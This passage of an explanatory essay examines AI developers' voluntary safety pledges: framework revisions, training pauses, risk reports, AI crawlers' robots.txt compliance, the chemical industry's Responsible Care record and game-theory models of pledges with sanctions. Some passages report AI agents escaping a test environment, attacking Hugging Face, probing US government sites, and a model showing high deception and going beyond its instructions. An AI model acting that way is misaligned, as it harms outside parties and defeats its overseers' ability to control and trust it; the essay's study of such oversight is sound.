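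Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. This is better than relaxing the requirements in secret, but OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions hold. If several developers adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to relax their safeguards in turn.

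In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk in its framework, which shows that a developer can also narrow a promise without mentioning competitors.

### Late frameworks and late reports

xAI, one of the Seoul signatories, published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 that applied only to future models. The company promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May, but did not publish the finished framework until 20 August. In the meantime, it released a new flagship model, Grok 4.

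Google's case is less clear. In 2023 it promised the White House that it would publish a report with every significant new model. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google defended the delay by saying the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The delay was short, but people were already using the model, and a safety report is most useful before they start.

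Anthropic has also missed a deadline, though by less. In a review of its first year under the policy, it reported completing one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. Some of the tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and one set was not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed testing, and dropped the fixed margin, saying that nobody could yet calculate one with confidence. Both arguments are reasonable, but a company that relaxes requirements after missing them can return to compliance without changing its practices.

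### Pauses that no rule required

In the second half of 2026, developers held back several times even though no regulator had threatened to fine them for continuing. OpenAI was the first. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

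The pause was limited. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. After two weeks it resumed some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Liu (2026), in Yicai's *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks*. OpenAI also introduced monitoring meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. That is a substantial running cost for a company whose operating loss had just grown to $12.3 billion in a quarter.

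OpenAI's framework may have contributed to the decision to pause. The company said a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which triggered stricter internal security requirements. But OpenAI's agents had also just attacked Hugging Face, so the company might have paused even without a framework.

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, stopping training of its latest models after its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI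 Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

Outsiders had trouble interpreting all this. Some commenters quoted by Liu suspected marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since nobody outside OpenAI could tell the difference. The shelving is harder to dismiss, because a company gains little by telling customers that its new product is deceptive. But the timing was also convenient. Beaumont (2026) points out in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day.

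Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). None of the clauses about rivals seems to have required the delay or the pause.

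Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A six-week pause by one developer does little to slow the field, because the developer continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors keep training. This supports part of Anthropic's argument for version 3.0, that a lone pause achieves little, but Anthropic could still use the six weeks to improve its security.

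Amodei attributes such restraint to what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can penalize careless developers. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and he agrees that commercial competition also discourages restraint. He rejects a complete halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" and wants legislation to slow everyone down.

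### Can outsiders check?

Since February 2026, Anthropic has published risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are safe enough to use. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, the danger that the models might pursue their own goals. As part of its case, Anthropic claims that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

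METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But METR based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

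METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So a qualified outsider with access could check Anthropic's reasoning and publish an unwelcome verdict, while a reader with only the public report would have been too optimistic. If the models were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do much harm, the argument for their safety also weakens with each more capable model.

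Even a reviewer with full access can examine only what the company has thought to include. Anthropic's February report overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors had held 133 million chats there with the filters against bioweapons help switched off. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed the mistake, which is how outsiders learned of it.

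In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. He praised the company on the condition that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". That condition is fair, but readers cannot check for themselves whether Anthropic meets it.

### Erosion or correction

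Critics think the revisions show competition weakening developers' promises. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did, and called the switch to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic's explanation supports this reading, since the company said it dropped its promise to stop because rivals might not stop.

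In an Effective Altruism Forum post also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite replies that the policy was never as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and also argues that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

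The timing of the changes is rough evidence for which reading is right. If Anthropic were only correcting early mistakes, it should loosen rules about as often when they have no immediate effect as when they are about to constrain it. Two of the changes don't fit this pattern well. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy under which crossing that threshold would have triggered stricter requirements.

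Neither coincidence proves bad faith. A company discovers that a rule is badly written when it first has to apply it, so corrections would also cluster around the time rules take effect. Anthropic has redefined the AI-research threshold twice since February, which suggests that the threshold is hard to define. It has also voluntarily added duties and met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, though Anthropic itself judged whether the system was good enough.

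Most of the changes to testing schedules and definitions were probably corrections of earlier mistakes. That explanation fits less well for the end of the promise to pause. Anthropic had concluded that pausing alone might be too costly, or even harmful; nobody had found that pausing was technically misguided. The promise was therefore always conditional on what competitors did, regardless of its wording.

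Some observers think Anthropic was right to admit this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of hard commitments but thinks that breaking them officially shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also prefer honesty about a company's constraints to commitments it will not follow. Eleven other companies had by then adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic's example may make it easier for them to drop their own promises to stop. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so it can keep rewriting the policy itself.

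## Robots.txt and the collection of training data

Outsiders can seldom check whether a developer has followed its safety framework, but they can more easily check a promise about how it collects training data. Many developers say their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, will obey robots.txt. Each website's owner writes this file to set out what crawlers may fetch, so the developer cannot loosen the rules. The site's server logs record which pages each crawler requested.

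### How the file works

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the root of a website. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, came up with it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his site, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines followed it informally for more than 20 years before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard in 2022.

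Site owners could not refuse OpenAI's training crawler by name until August 2023, when the company introduced GPTBot, as PPC Land recounts. A refusal might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

The site's owner names the crawler in the first line, asks it to stay away from the whole site in the second, and makes an exception for the press pages in the third. A cooperative crawler fetches this file first and skips whatever the owner has disallowed.

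The robots.txt protocol cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. The server will send a page to anyone who requests it, unless the site's owner has set up a separate block. RFC Editor's *RFC 9309*, the text of the standard, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". Operators also choose the names their crawlers give, so they can label a crawler as Google's or as an ordinary browser.

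Sites added refusals quickly once they knew what the crawlers were for. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined websites that often supply AI training data. Restrictions on AI crawlers were nearly nonexistent in April 2023. A year later they covered more than 5% of the text in the training sets studied, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites, according to the figures in *terms.txt* (2026). By September 2026, nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to well-behaved AI crawlers, according to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. (Zyte sells scraping tools.)

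### Whether crawlers obey

The most detailed test was run at Duke University in early 2025. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of the robots.txt file on one busy university site, each in place for two weeks. The first permitted access to nearly everything. The second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third permitted most crawlers to visit only one section of the site, and the fourth disallowed most of them from the whole site. The university exempted eight crawlers, mainly those of search engines such as Google and Bing.

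Average compliance across all types of bot was 62% for the delay, 31% for the one-section rule and 26% for the full refusal, and the researchers conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The crawlers that collect training data did not fit this pattern, as their compliance was 56% for the delay, 35% for the one-section rule and 77% for the full refusal. The table shows some of the AI-related crawlers.

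| Crawler | Promised to obey? | 30-second delay | One section only | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, fetches pages for users) | Yes | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| Amazonbot (Amazon, AI search) | Yes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
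| Applebot (Apple, AI search) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | No | 93% | 90% | 20% |

The scores for the three rules are not directly comparable. Many bots already left 30 seconds between requests without being asked, and a bot that requested only one page counted as compliant. Some of the drop from 62% to 26% is therefore probably because bots could easily satisfy the first rule by accident.

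The last column matters most to a site owner who wants to stay out of training data, and it shows that OpenAI and Anthropic did what they had promised. An earlier, smaller study by Enze Liu and colleagues had a similar result. Of the seven AI crawlers that visited its test site, six had promised to obey robots.txt and did. The seventh, Bytespider, had made no such promise and did not obey it.

Apple may not have broken its promise, although Applebot looks like the obvious offender. Apple's documentation says that if a robots.txt file gives instructions for Google's crawler and none for Applebot, Applebot follows Google's. The Duke file allowed Google's crawler, so Apple may have followed its published rule while doing the opposite of what the university wanted.

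The evidence for the well-known training crawlers is encouraging but limited. The researchers logged only about 1,200 visits from GPTBot and 700 from ClaudeBot across 36 sites in 40 days. They could score only bots that gave a recognisable name, which made up 42% of recorded visits. The rest came from people and unidentified bots. This kind of study would not detect a developer that collected forbidden pages with an unnamed crawler or bought them from someone who had.

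A crawler that follows robots.txt may still be slow to detect a new restriction. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently rechecked the file within a week.

*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports more recent data from the analytics firm ScalePost. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low percentage provides almost no evidence about compliance, because a crawler can read the file once and apply it to thousands of page requests. The 0.15% still amounts to about 1.5 million checks, or up to 1,000 per property per day.

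### The crawlers' side

OpenAI's ChatGPT-User obeyed the full refusal at Duke. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI later removed from its documentation the commitment to follow robots.txt when a person asks ChatGPT to open a page. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports that by August 2026 ChatGPT's fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it. OpenAI did not technically break its promise because it had changed it first, as developers did with their safety frameworks.

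There is a reasonable argument for the change. A browser doesn't check robots.txt when someone clicks a link, and a program that opens one page at one person's request is doing something similar. The argument is weaker when the program reads fifty pages to answer one question and the person visits none of them, because publishers then pay to serve the pages and get no readers in return.

Developers can also fairly complain that the signals are unclear. *aipref update* points out that to write good rules, a site owner has to know every crawler and its purpose, and that new crawlers appear all the time. Some crawlers serve several purposes, so a rule meant to stop training can also remove a site from search. *Terms.txt* attributes more than a third of classified crawler requests to these crawlers. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI said that many creators do not control the websites where their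 work appears. For example, a novelist cannot edit the robots.txt file of a site that quotes the novel.

The public also has an interest in open access. Longpre and colleagues argued that tight controls may degrade the training datasets that researchers share openly. A developer that obeys robots.txt refusals gives up data that a less scrupulous rival will collect. Anthropic cited a larger version of this problem when it dropped its promise to pause.

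### Blocks, prices and lawsuits

Site owners have increasingly stopped relying on robots.txt requests. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for many websites, described their choice as leaving content open and risking unwanted uses, or putting it behind a login and losing much of the audience. Since July 2025 it has offered a third option by blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and letting some sites charge crawlers for each page.

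Unlike a fine, a block mostly reduces G in the deterrence formula, the gain from breaking the rule, because the crawler doesn't get the page. A block costs the site little and needs no court. It also works wherever the developer has its headquarters, while copyright law may not, because whether it applies can depend on where the training happens. But a block cannot recover pages that a developer has already collected.

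Blocking a crawler by name works best against companies that name their crawlers honestly, which are also the most likely to obey robots.txt anyway. Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity had disguised a crawler as an ordinary Chrome browser after sites blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity disputed this and said Cloudflare had misunderstood the traffic. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, which is close to a penalty because it affected the company's access to many sites at once.

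Some publishers have instead switched to disallowing bots by default. Reuters and Time now block AI bots they have not approved (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*), and *The Wall Street Journal* began disallowing bots by default in November (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). Under this system, a crawler that identifies itself honestly can be given access, so developers have a reason to identify their crawlers. However, archives, researchers and new search engines also have to ask each publisher for permission.

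Smaller newsrooms can block crawlers too. *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026) describes how a San Francisco Bay Area news outlet found a way to keep out bots that had ignored its refusal. But a small outlet has little to sell afterwards. Large publishers can use a block to help sell a licence, because a developer is more likely to pay for an archive it cannot easily take. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the newspaper reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

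Websites can barely threaten Google by blocking it, because a site that blocked Google's main crawler would disappear from its search results. Google lets sites separately refuse the use of their content to train its Gemini models, without any effect on search. It took longer to let them opt out of AI-written answers in search. Google began testing that control around June 2026, after Britain's competition authority had imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*.

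Lawsuits could lead to larger penalties, but ignoring robots.txt is a weak basis for a lawsuit in the United States. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented a technical protection by ignoring its robots.txt files. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Publishers can still sue for copyright infringement or breach of a site's terms. Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of its terms in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had accessed its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic denied wrongdoing. If Reddit's allegation is true, ClaudeBot's perfect score at Duke was not typical of its behavior.

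### A shared signal for AI training

Since early 2025, an IETF working group has been working on a way for sites to state which uses of their content they object to, instead of listing crawlers one by one. Its main draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, defines AI training as using material "to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". It has separate categories for search and for giving material to a trained model as input. The group aimed to have a proposed standard by August 2026, but the September draft still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. The draft also states that it does not ensure that anyone follows the preferences.

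Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed a single opt-out from AI training. Anthropic's Kevin Kelley submitted his own draft for it on 30 October 2026. Under the draft, a site can write `User-Agent: __usage_ai-training` where it would normally name a crawler, and that one refusal applies to every participating developer. Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027 and Google intends to from early 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic have given no firm date (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Meta has not committed to it.

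Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the draft has no official status but may become the standard in practice because of who supports it. She also finds it notable that the draft includes no matching signal for search, given that two of its backers control almost the entire search market. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called the training opt-out signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying pages from other scrapers or using public archives such as Common Crawl.

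The new signal would be more convenient for site owners, but it would make breaches harder to detect. Owners can see in their server logs when GPTBot fetches a page that is closed to it. If a search crawler fetches a page that is open to search but closed to training, they can't tell from the logs whether the company later trains on it.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, a browser setting available from 2011, was a similar signal that asked websites not to track the user. Companies that honoured it stood to lose advertising revenue, and users could rarely tell which companies ignored it because they could not see what happened to their data.

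A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, spent more than seven years on the details. Advertisers and privacy advocates could not agree whether companies had to stop collecting data or only stop using it to target advertisements. In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn the setting on by default in Internet Explorer, and advertising groups replied that they did not have to honour a choice the user had not made. The working group closed in January 2019, citing insufficient adoption. Apple removed the setting from its browser that year, and Mozilla followed in 2025.

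The dispute over defaults has already come up again. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, objects that Kelley's draft treats training as permitted unless a site refuses. If network providers refused on behalf of all their customers, developers could argue, as advertisers did, that the signal no longer expressed anyone's choice.

Robots.txt has lasted much longer than Do Not Track, probably because search engines needed the goodwill of websites, and websites could detect and block crawlers that ignored it. Global Privacy Control, the successor to Do Not Track, is backed by law. California requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell personal data, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that included its failure to do so. The nearest equivalent for AI training is the EU's code of practice, under which developers that sign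 commit to following machine-readable refusals.

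## The chemical industry's safety pledge and a model of pledges with sanctions

AI developers made their pledges recently, and outsiders can measure few of the results. The American chemical industry made a similar pledge in 1989, when its plants already had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. Economists have used these reports to compare companies that made the pledge with companies that did not, before and after the industry brought in outside auditors.

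### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

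Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what a company should do but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. Andrew King and Michael Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because antitrust rules often restrict how far competitors can punish one another.

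### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the government's emissions records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's pollution with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

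Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members from the start, which makes the programme's effect hard to measure. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, and more effective if companies that were going to cut pollution anyway joined for the credit.

Members were larger and better known than non-members (King and Lenox measured recognition by asking business students which company names they knew), and they were dirtier than other companies in the same branch of the industry. Dirty companies had more to gain from membership because it offered them advice and some protection, since after an accident a member could say it had followed accepted practice.

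After allowing for size, starting pollution and other differences, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. They also ran a stricter test that compared each company before and after it joined or left. That estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies changed status. The safest conclusion is that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster.

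The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, but non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. With total emissions falling, anyone who looked only at members' progress would probably have called the programme a success.

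Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with selection more directly. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join the programme but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. In an earlier draft, they give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it would not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If the Louisiana plant pollutes less when such pressure brings Dow into the programme, the reduction can be attributed to the programme.

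Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that a company's plants affect one another's pollution only through membership. If Dow had moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, for instance, the programme would look worse than it was. Still, two quite different methods showed no reduction in pollution.

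Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the method. A company loses money and equipment in an explosion, whereas its neighbours suffer most of the harm from its routine emissions. Members may have followed the codes only where doing so saved them money.

### What outside auditors changed

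In 2002, the industry replied to King and Lenox in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. It made independent certification compulsory from 2005. Every member had to complete its first outside audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested whether this helped. They measured how emissions changed at members' plants after 2005 and subtracted the change at non-members' plants to remove effects common to the whole industry. They also corrected for selection with methods like Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's. They found no discernible effect of certification on emissions across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*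 used a similar comparison for accidents at 1,460 plants and found no significant effect either.

In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues explain that certification required a company to have a system for setting and checking environmental goals, but did not set a level of emissions. This is a likely explanation for the result, and the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 have the same weakness. Certification also had less left to improve because government rules covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

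Audits of this kind are sometimes useful. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Vidovic and colleagues consider two studies of that standard the most systematic, and both found that certified plants cut emissions more than others did.

The American nuclear industry's self-regulation had outside enforcement, which Responsible Care lacked. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected plants and twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite a judgment that the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but note that it dealt with fewer companies, which competed less. They conclude that a pledge may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril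 of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on either pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

### A race between two developers

Responsible Care never had a serious sanction, so its record cannot show what effect one would have had. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this question with a mathematical model. Two developers race to complete 100 steps of work for a prize of 10,000. In each round, a developer acts either safely, which costs 1 and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps, where s is 1.5 in the main example. The two also share an income of 4 in every round, in proportion to their speed.

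A developer that wins by being unsafe may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. Let r be the probability of disaster for a developer that is unsafe throughout. With r at 60%, the model's formulas give these average payoffs per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, which gives each of them 50 a round, and each also earns 1 a round after costs, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in about 67 rounds. The prize and income together are worth about 152 a round, but the unsafe developer has only a 40% chance of keeping them, so its expected payoff is 61 a round. Each developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so both end up with 31 a round instead of the 51 they would get if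 both were safe.

Whether this dilemma arises depends on the risk. The prize is large enough to ignore the smaller sums, and being unsafe multiplies the rate at which a pair of developers earns it by s but leaves each with only a (1 − r) chance of keeping its share. Both are better off safe when

r > 1 − 1/s,

which is 33% for s = 1.5. That does not mean they will be safe. The model has a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whichever behaviour has paid best. Safety spreads more easily than recklessness only when

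r > 1 − 1/(3s),

or 78%. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer earns s from unsafe rivals and 2s from safe ones, whose half of the prize it takes. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe work that leaves them all worse off.

### Adding pledges and punishment

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, an earlier paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), added punishment to this race without pledges. A safe developer that sees its rival act unsafely can slow the rival down in the next round, but this also slows the safe developer somewhat. In practice, the developer might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse to work with it.

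The 2021 model lets developers make a pledge before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that pledged and then acted unsafely can be punished. There are five types of developer:

| Type | Joins the pledge? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if its rival also pledges, unsafe if not; punishes a rival that cheats |
| Quiet signatory | Yes | The same, but leaves the punishing to others |
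| Cheater | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Safe outsider | No | Always safe |

In the earlier race with a 60% risk, if punishment takes one step per round from the cheater and 0.3 from the punisher, then after the first round the cheater moves at 0.5 steps and the punisher at 0.7. The punisher therefore finishes first and takes the prize. The cheater earns about 1.7 a round, compared with 51 if it had kept its word. If the other signatory had not punished it, the cheater would have earned 61. A pledge that nobody enforces therefore rewards cheating, much as Responsible Care gave dirty companies the benefits of membership whether or not they cleaned up.

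If the punisher also loses a full step by punishing, it stops advancing. The cheater finishes after about 198 rounds and averages about 22, which is still less than it would have made honestly. But the punisher loses about 1 a round, and some cheaters can survive in the population.

A developer that openly refuses the pledge cannot be punished for taking risks, but refusing doesn't help it much when the risk is 60%. Signatories stop taking precautions when they face a rival that has refused, so both get a payoff of 31. When the risk is only 20%, two unsafe developers average 62 each, more than the 51 they would get from a pledge, so they refuse. The option to refuse lets developers sign when the risk is high and take risks openly when it is low, without a regulator having to know how large the risk is.

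The next table compares the three arrangements for s = 1.5.

| Risk of disaster | No punishment | Punish all unsafe work | Punish only broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe, which suits both developers | Too much caution if punishment is cheap and strong | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe, which hurts both developers | Safer, but much unsafe work remains if punishment is inefficient | Usually safer still |
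| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Safe |

So pledges with sanctions work better than no rules only when risk is in the middle range. They work better than rules for everyone when risk is low or in the lower part of the middle range. At a risk of 75%, both approaches already make most developers safe. The results are similar if an outside institution, such as the European Union, imposes the penalties. Halving the institution's penalty reduces the excess caution that universal rules cause at low risk, but it also makes developers less safe in the middle range.

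### How real developers differ

The model includes only the developers' own gains and losses, so Han and colleagues leave out harm to others when they call unsafe work the better outcome at low risk. If a frontier AI system caused a disaster, most of the victims could be outsiders. Counting them would make safe work the better outcome at lower levels of risk, which would weaken the case for letting developers refuse a pledge. This is the model's most serious limitation as a guide to AI policy, because Han and colleagues' argument against universal rules depends on unsafe work being better when risk is low.

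Punishers in the model always see a breach, but in practice outsiders often cannot, so the 53% average on the 2023 White House commitments is only a rough guide to compliance. But detection may not need to be perfect. Suppose the risk of disaster is 60%, and a cheater either gets caught early and ends up with 1.7 a round or escapes entirely and gets 61. A 17% chance of being caught would then be enough to make cheating not worthwhile. At a 40% risk, a cheater who escapes gets 91, and the chance of being caught would have to be 45%.

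These chances are low because the punishment is severe enough to cut the cheater's speed by two-thirds and make it lose the race. Bad publicity would not slow a frontier developer nearly that much. Losing access to chips might, but a supplier that cut off a large customer would lose the revenue, and rivals that organised a boycott together could run into the same antitrust rules as the chemical companies. Developers, like the quiet signatory, can also leave the punishing to others. An institution avoids this problem, but Han and colleagues leave the cost of running one to future work.

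Refusal also works differently outside the model. Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the September 2026 accord, and the signatories did not say they would drop their precautions in response. Without that threat, a company that refuses can gain from its rivals' restraint. Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses about competitors come closer to the model, since they let the developer take fewer precautions if others do. But in the model, each developer's choice holds for the whole race. A real developer can sign, gain goodwill, and rewrite the promise before it becomes burdensome, which is neither cheating nor refusing. For sanctions to work as they do in the model, a pledge would have to restrict withdrawal, perhaps with a notice period.

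### People in the same race

The developers in the model copy whichever strategies earn more. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a version of the race in pairs. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The maximum risk of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

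People often chose to be unsafe, even when the maximum was 90%. Raising it from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, nor did a player's general attitude to risk. Players were more likely to be unsafe if their opponent had just been unsafe, and those who started unsafe tended to stay that way. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though the evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so other researchers should repeat them.

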